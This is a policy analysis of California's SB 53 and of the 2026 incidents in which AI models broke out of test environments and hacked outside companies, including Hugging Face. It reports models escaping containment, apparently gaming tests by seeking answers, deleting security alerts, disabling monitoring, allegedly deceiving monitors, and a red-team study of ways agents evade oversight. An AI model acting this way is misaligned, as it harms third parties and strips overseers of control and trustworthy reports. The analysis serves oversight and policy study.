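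A public index also misses what companies tell governments in private. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed how 13 developers document the effects of their models. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) says the reviewers read more than 150 documents and looked at practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. They found uneven progress. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use fit that description. Companies may be telling officials more and the public less, and outside researchers could measure only the drop in public disclosure.

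### What companies published before and after SB 53

The leading companies already had most of the documents that SB 53 requires. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in November 2025 that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). They had more difficulty with details, such as how to protect trade secrets. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks before the act existed, though most of the frameworks scored poorly against standards from other industries.

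Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the danger that models sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. Anthropic said much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy dating from 2023. It kept that policy as a separate document, so a promise that appears only there probably falls outside the act's duty to follow the published framework, although the act's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

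OpenAI took longer to produce a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which appeared in 2026 and is mainly a guide for regulators. When SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's promises were in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, before the act became law.

Reports on individual models show the same continuity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) appeared five weeks after the act took effect. It contains far more than the act requires, including detailed results of attacks on simulated computer networks and findings from two outside testers, Irregular and Apollo Research. But OpenAI had introduced its main cyber tests in system cards during 2025 and had been extending them since.

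SB 53 mostly required what the most open companies were already doing. It added a penalty for breaking a promise, regular reports to the state, and a requirement to keep publishing. It may have changed more at companies that had published little. xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 Index with 14 points, had already trained a model well above the act's compute threshold. Its documents are more likely to contain new content than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

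Some evidence suggests that frameworks influence what developers do, but it comes from the companies. OpenAI says its framework prompted it to strengthen safeguards and expand testing in June 2025, as its models approached the company's "high" threshold for biology. This happened before SB 53, so even if the account is accurate, it supports having a framework more than it supports a law requiring one.

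### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it might remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a large scale. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required, which, if true, probably violated SB 53.

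OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that describes the risk from each dangerous capability and lists the required safeguards beside it. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives or works against its developer. The list of safeguards includes nothing about how long the model can work alone.

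*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the wording was "ambiguous" and that critics had misread it. The column on risks includes a warning about models that could get round sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said the misalignment safeguards addressed this combined risk, so a model without long-range autonomy didn't need them. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it had explained its reading in the system card.

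OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to defeat the company's monitoring. But the wording better supports the critics. The same list makes other safeguards conditional on external or internal deployment, so its drafters could have added a condition about autonomy and didn't. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

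The claim about autonomy is also open to doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and the system card describes this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the attack. But it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of longer, multi-stage operations. Nolan reported that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

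OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from beginning to end. But it didn't apply the misalignment safeguards because it had not found long-range autonomy, which its framework defines in much the same terms. If OpenAI had been as cautious in its uncertainty about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards.

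California has not publicly settled the question. In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place, this time after its models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation of that attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

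California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the July attack, and its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

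The February dispute is good evidence that people use the documents, because The Midas Project could compare a published promise with a published system card and make a specific accusation within days. The dispute offers little evidence that disclosure improves conduct, since OpenAI defended its decision and critics were questioning the same safeguard five months later.

### What disclosure did in other industries

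Other industries have had disclosure laws for long enough that researchers can measure their effects. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 water utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. During that time, a federal law began requiring utilities to report to customers each year on water quality, and larger utilities had to mail the reports. The law reduced the larger utilities' violations of drinking water rules by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers can't usually switch water companies, so embarrassment and political pressure were probably enough to bring about these reductions.

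Publishing existing information in a new place can also help. Listed American mining companies had to start including their safety records, which were already public, in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines that the rule didn't cover. Safety citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%. This is encouraging for SB 53 because it suggests that a law can change conduct even if it mostly makes companies repeat what they already publish.

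The evidence for the most famous success, restaurant hygiene grades, is much weaker. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display the grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. As the outbreak passed, neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading saw the same improvement. Crediting SB 53 with a fall in AI incidents after the bad summer of 2026 could be the same mistake.

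Disclosure can also do harm if companies find an easier way to look good than improving. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients there with patients in other states. They found that surgeons had begun to avoid the sickest patients, who were most likely to raise their published death rates. Costs rose and the sickest patients fared worse. An AI developer could similarly improve its published results by testing less thoroughly, which would make it less likely to find dangerous abilities.

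Self-reported figures can improve faster than the conditions they describe. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by almost half in roughly the first decade. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always match the measured ones. There is no equivalent independent measurement of what happens inside an AI company.

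Clinical trials are the closest parallel to safety frameworks. Researchers testing a drug now register in advance which result will count as success, much as a developer announces which test score will count as dangerous. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, but afterwards only 2 of 25 did. Other practices changed too, but researchers who have named their main result in advance can't quietly replace it with a more flattering one. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its safeguard rule in the same document that reported the model's results.

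A registration law also needs enforcement. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors had reported results on time for only 41% of the trials, and at all for 64%. The researchers blamed regulators for not enforcing the law.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

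Fung, Graham and Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. A business choosing between two models can read their system cards and threaten to buy elsewhere. But it will care most about risks to itself, and the victims of a pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the developer. Legislators and regulators therefore have to be the main readers of SB 53's documents, because they have the strongest reason to act for everyone else.

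AI developers' disclosures are also hard to compare. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, whereas water utilities all face the same legal limit for lead. A reader therefore can't tell whether a model that one company rates as "high" is more dangerous than one that another rates as acceptable. A common set of tests would help, provided that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

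The successes above also involved frequent events. Massachusetts had hundreds of utilities and many violations to count, but AI catastrophes are too rare for a yearly count to be useful. Researchers could instead count smaller failures that make a catastrophe more likely, such as escapes from test environments, unanswered alarms and slow shutdowns. SB 53 requires very little reporting of these failures. It will probably produce few reports of serious incidents, and nobody will be able to calculate a rate from its yearly public summaries unless companies also disclose how many agents they ran.

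### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. If a hurried team might skip some tests, a cautious lawyer will prefer "we will conduct appropriate testing" to "we will run 500 escape tests before any internal use". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as little more than a duty for companies to adopt a plan of their own choosing and be honest about it. Stricter enforcement of that duty gives companies more reason to choose an undemanding plan.

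Research on financial disclosure suggests that the threat of lawsuits can make companies disclose less. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies in 827 American lawsuits over misleading disclosures and found that they told investors less afterwards. Protection from lawsuits can have the opposite effect. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection for forecasts made in good faith, and Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform*, found that technology and drug companies then issued more forecasts. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith may also encourage disclosure, though it covers only misleading statements and doesn't excuse a company that fails to follow its framework.

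The direct cost of breaking a promise is small, because SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If making a precise promise gave a company a 5% chance each year of incurring one maximum penalty, the expected cost would be $50,000 a year, or 0.01% of revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. Bad publicity, private lawsuits and demands for internal records would worry most companies more.

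Much of the vagueness in today's frameworks also predates SB 53, so the law can't have caused it. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for paying more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. It also complained that the framework didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". But other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the section the review praised contained the promise that got OpenAI into trouble a year later.

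Developers may respond by writing clearer promises that cover less. OpenAI could have avoided the 2026 dispute over whether its safeguards were conditional by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its list of safeguards. Outsiders could then have debated in 2025 whether the condition was wise, which would have been a more useful argument. A narrow promise is worse than a broad one the company keeps, but better than a broad one that turns out not to apply when someone tries to rely on it.

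A vague statement can also get a company into trouble, even though the company might think it safer than a number. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state's suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General objects, among other things, to the company's broad assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

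California could do more to discourage vague frameworks. New York already requires detailed ones, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. California could also interpret unclear frameworks against the developers that wrote them, as courts do with insurers and unclear policies. Developers would then have a reason to fix any ambiguity they found before releasing a model. Officials could be strict about false accounts of tests a company has already run and more lenient about forecasts that turn out wrong.

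None of these measures would stop companies from promising less, but someone could track how much they promise. Large developers have to publish and explain each material change to their frameworks. An official or a university team could take the versions in force in January 2026, list every commitment that an outsider could check, and repeat the exercise each year.

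## What the reporting rules did in the 2026 incidents

California's legislature required incident reporting in SB 53 to keep officials "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The rules had been in force for about six months when models from several leading developers broke into other organisations' systems. None of the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta models triggered the act's reporting rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

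### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, including its flagship, Sol, when they got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. California later alleged in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

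Similar incidents at other developers soon became public. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) reported Meta's case, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported Google's.

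### Applying California's definition

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if it poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the definition, which has four parts:

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
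|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury" | The agents reached data and credentials, and injured nobody |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The damage fell far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its models, but they injured nobody |
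| A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. That is clearly right for the first three parts of the threshold, because the attack did too little damage. It was still the kind of event the legislature had in mind, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

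The part about deception is harder to judge. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, and the state now alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them. OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, so it could not easily claim that it had been trying to elicit deception. But the act also requires evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company could argue that the break-in did not meet this requirement because its consequences were modest, while a critic could point out that 700 agents attacked a real company for two days. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four cases, so they are easier to judge.

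A later discovery may fit this part of the definition better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The developer is the first to judge whether such behaviour raises catastrophic risk enough to report. Because incident reports are exempt from public records requests, outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

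The bill's definition was wider in July 2025. It covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and deception of the developer without any test of catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have found it hard to deny that the attack caused financial damage, because Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. By September legislators had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes this and other changes to opponents' concerns.

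From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the office has received reports only of events that meet the definition, the first summary could omit the best-known AI incidents of 2026. Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have sent one, but the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

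### How the authorities heard

The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment two days later.

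OpenAI chose how much to say and when. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report after an internal review but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its announcement. Under SB 53, a developer with a reportable incident would have had to send the state at least a short description within 15 days of discovering it.

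Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). 高 adds that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### What European law required

The EU's duty to report incidents may have covered the attack. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines these as failures that lead, directly or indirectly, to:

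- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in that exposed five datasets isn't obviously on this list, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also sets a reporting timetable that covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A developer must send an initial report on such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days for other serious harm.

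OpenAI therefore probably owed the AI Office a report within five days if the breach counted as serious. It could have argued that the consequences were too limited to count, or that the Act didn't cover a model not yet on the European market, although signatories to the Code are supposed to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. Benifei's complaint suggests that no report reached the AI Office before the blog post, but a member of parliament might not know about a confidential notice.

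The Commission could have done little about a missing report in July 2026, because its powers to investigate and fine developers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

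On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted the act to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. It defined these as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

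This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and perhaps a failed attempt that could have succeeded, but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without threatening anyone else. The request also focuses on monitoring, but officials would learn nothing from it unless the law required developers to report what they found.

An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the changes could protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller competitors might struggle to afford the same. The security requirements could mean rebuilding a company's test systems, so the worry is reasonable there. It is a weak objection to incident reports, because a company can write them in a few days from records it should already have.

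### The investigation and the suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, after investigating the attack and subpoenaing OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Bonta relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous. The public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. Governments have traditionally used it against hazards such as pollution, so the court will have to decide whether inadequately contained AI models can pose a similar threat to the public.

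Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, but no penalties under SB 53. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. But court orders matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because a judge could make it change how it tests models and give up profits from the practices at issue.

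The complaint also contains the best evidence of what public disclosure missed. It says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta says OpenAI still refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta dismissed the company's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

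These are allegations, and the court hasn't ruled on them. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has the same problem and that the state has singled OpenAI out. It says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. But if the figures of 80 and 27 are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents.

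### Reporting rules that would have caught the attack

Other rules, some of which California had already considered, would probably have required a report:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Would it cover the attack? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, according to the state | 15 days |
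| SB 53 as of July 2025 | Among other things, loss of control that damages money or property | Probably | 15 days |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Among other things, a model acting unasked, or a critical failure of controls, that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Among other things, a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Five days |
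| OpenAI's proposal | Conduct in training or testing that could break another organisation's security and expose its confidential information | Yes, if developers had to report what their monitoring found | Not specified |

Extending SB 53 to internal testing would not have been enough to require a report on Sol, because the act would also have needed a lower harm threshold. The act doesn't exclude incidents inside the company, since the state's reporting form must already ask whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model. But it misses a model whose training has so far used fewer than 10^26 operations, because that model is not yet a "frontier model".

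With a lower threshold, officials would have learned of the attack only after it happened. They might have been warned beforehand if companies had to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The behaviour behind the attack formed in May, according to Otto's (2026) article *OpenAI*, which covers the company's August report. If OpenAI had recognised the danger by the end of May, a 15-day rule would have required it to report to officials by mid-June, about four weeks before Hugging Face detected the break-in. OpenAI may have understood the pattern only in hindsight, in which case no deadline would have helped. But the state alleges that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack.

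If California had received a report in June, it could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem and warned other developers to check their test environments. Such a warning might have led someone to look for the kind of misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models break out.

### What aviation does with near misses

The California working group behind SB 53 suggested an AI incident registry like the ones in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. American aviation adopted confidential reporting after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly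 missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees something dangerous can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards, and alerts the people who can correct them. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports to penalise the people who sent them. If it learns of an accidental violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board.

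A reporting system for AI incidents could use the same two channels, one compulsory and one confidential. The report on the Hugging Face attack would go through the compulsory channel, and the state could use it in court. The report on the behaviour in May would go through the confidential channel, so the developer would have less reason to fear that an honest report would become evidence against it. Kolt and colleagues proposed similar protection from liability in 2024.

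The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot who hides a mistake can't stop the co-pilot or the controller from reporting it, whereas an AI company often holds all the records of what happened in its test environment. Pilots also risk their own lives when they ignore a hazard. A confidential reporting channel for AI would therefore need to accept reports from individual employees as well as companies, and inspectors would sometimes have to check those reports against the company's logs.

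A low threshold can also produce more reports than officials can review. American banks face penalties if they fail to report a suspicious transaction but none if they report a harmless one, so they report a great many. The US Treasury received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. AI developers would have the same incentive to over-report under a vague near-miss rule.

Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and their monitors flag one task in 10,000. If every flag required a report, the state would receive about 182,500 reports a year. Reading them at half an hour each would occupy about 50 full-time staff, more than the EU's entire evaluation unit. Most would describe an agent that tried to get access to something, was blocked and gave up. Suppose instead that developers had to report only when an agent entered a system without permission or disabled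 its monitoring. If each developer had 80 such cases a year, the state would receive 400 reports, and a staff of four could give each one two days of one person's time.

### What each side can claim

OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face breach without a law requiring it to, and other developers followed, which gives some support to the case for voluntary commitments. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. When the state acted, it used general laws that long predated SB 53, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its own inquiry. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so silence was a poor option for OpenAI. Companies had also promised little beforehand. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)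 records that OpenAI had formal plans for responding to incidents, but found no serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that voluntary disclosure is enough.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can argue that the law failed because legislators had narrowed it, which they can reverse. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California's remaining work includes making sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches government. In his September order, Newsom asked officials to consider a wider definition. Yet the narrowing was one of the concessions needed to pass the law. If a disclosure law has to satisfy the companies it covers, it may keep missing the incidents they least want to report.

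Supporters of binding standards can argue that even a prompt report wouldn't have closed the hole in OpenAI's test environment. Another model escaped in September, after two months of publicity, and OpenAI paused training. The incidents support rules on containment and a power to halt unsafe tests. They give much less support to requiring approval before release, because the models did the damage during testing, and a regulator licensing the finished product might not have examined the test environment.

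## Who should check developers, and with what powers?

Developers write their own training reports, assessments and disclosures, so each of these tools depends on someone else being able to check them. If California is right that OpenAI published only about a third of its incidents, an official needed a subpoena to uncover the rest. Possible checkers include the developer's own staff, outside evaluators who work inside the company, private auditors and government officials.

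| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | They see the work every day | High | Low, because the company pays them and can fire them | None, though they can alert the authorities |
| Evaluators inside the company | Close to an employee's, where the agreement allows it | High, but few people have it | Partial, because the company can end the arrangement | None, though they can publish |
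| Private auditors | Whatever the law or the contract provides | Good on procedures, unproven on AI | Depends on who chooses and pays them | None, though they can report a failure |
| Government | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Limited by staff numbers and salaries | Separate from the company, but open to political pressure | Orders and fines, where a statute provides them |

### Employees who report dangers

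An engineer who sees an agent switch off an alert knows about it long before an auditor could. California's SB 53 protects a frontier developer's employees from punishment for reporting if their work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the act has been breached or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

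If an employee shows in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The act doesn't protect contractors or most ordinary employees. A data-centre technician who discovers that someone has disabled a monitoring system isn't covered if safety is not part of the job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An older state law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. It doesn't protect someone who reports a practice that is dangerous but legal, which is a serious omission when companies choose their own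 safety thresholds.

European protection covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. The AI Office also runs a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the report must concern a breach of the law, and protection against dismissal comes from national employment law. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

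A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

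The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to METR could still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company could also use such a policy to get rid of a critic. SB 53 may be of little use to the researchers even if their account is correct. Employees who assess risk are probably covered, but the act protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR isn't one of them. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had taken the same concerns to the Attorney General. California could close this gap by adding state-approved evaluators to the list of recipients.

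### Evaluators inside the company

Six days after OpenAI announced the firings, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators are meant to see the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

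Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, according to the most detailed account of the terms, Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). That encouragement addresses the question at issue in the OpenAI dispute.

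OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Offices, laptops and internal tools, much as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information |
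| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | No equivalent right announced |

Anthropic's terms are better for METR on paper. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential, so OpenAI's ground for redaction could cover much of what an assessor finds. A delay also matters if the company releases the model in the meantime. But OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of bringing in four organisations with different skills. For example, Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire for studying models' internal workings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

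Access of this kind has already led to findings that an outsider could not have made. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company had other reasons to act after that summer's incidents, so the change can't be credited entirely to the researchers, but they gave it a specific list of weaknesses to fix.

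The right to redact can still leave readers with little to examine. For its November review of Anthropic's work on automated research, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the October terms describe. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was removed. In a companion assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore couldn't check the reasoning behind this alarming estimate.

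Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The examiners work inside the company in both cases, but their authority differs. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, who work for an agency that can give the bank orders. METR's team, by contrast, is there because Anthropic invited it. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by placing government evaluators inside companies.

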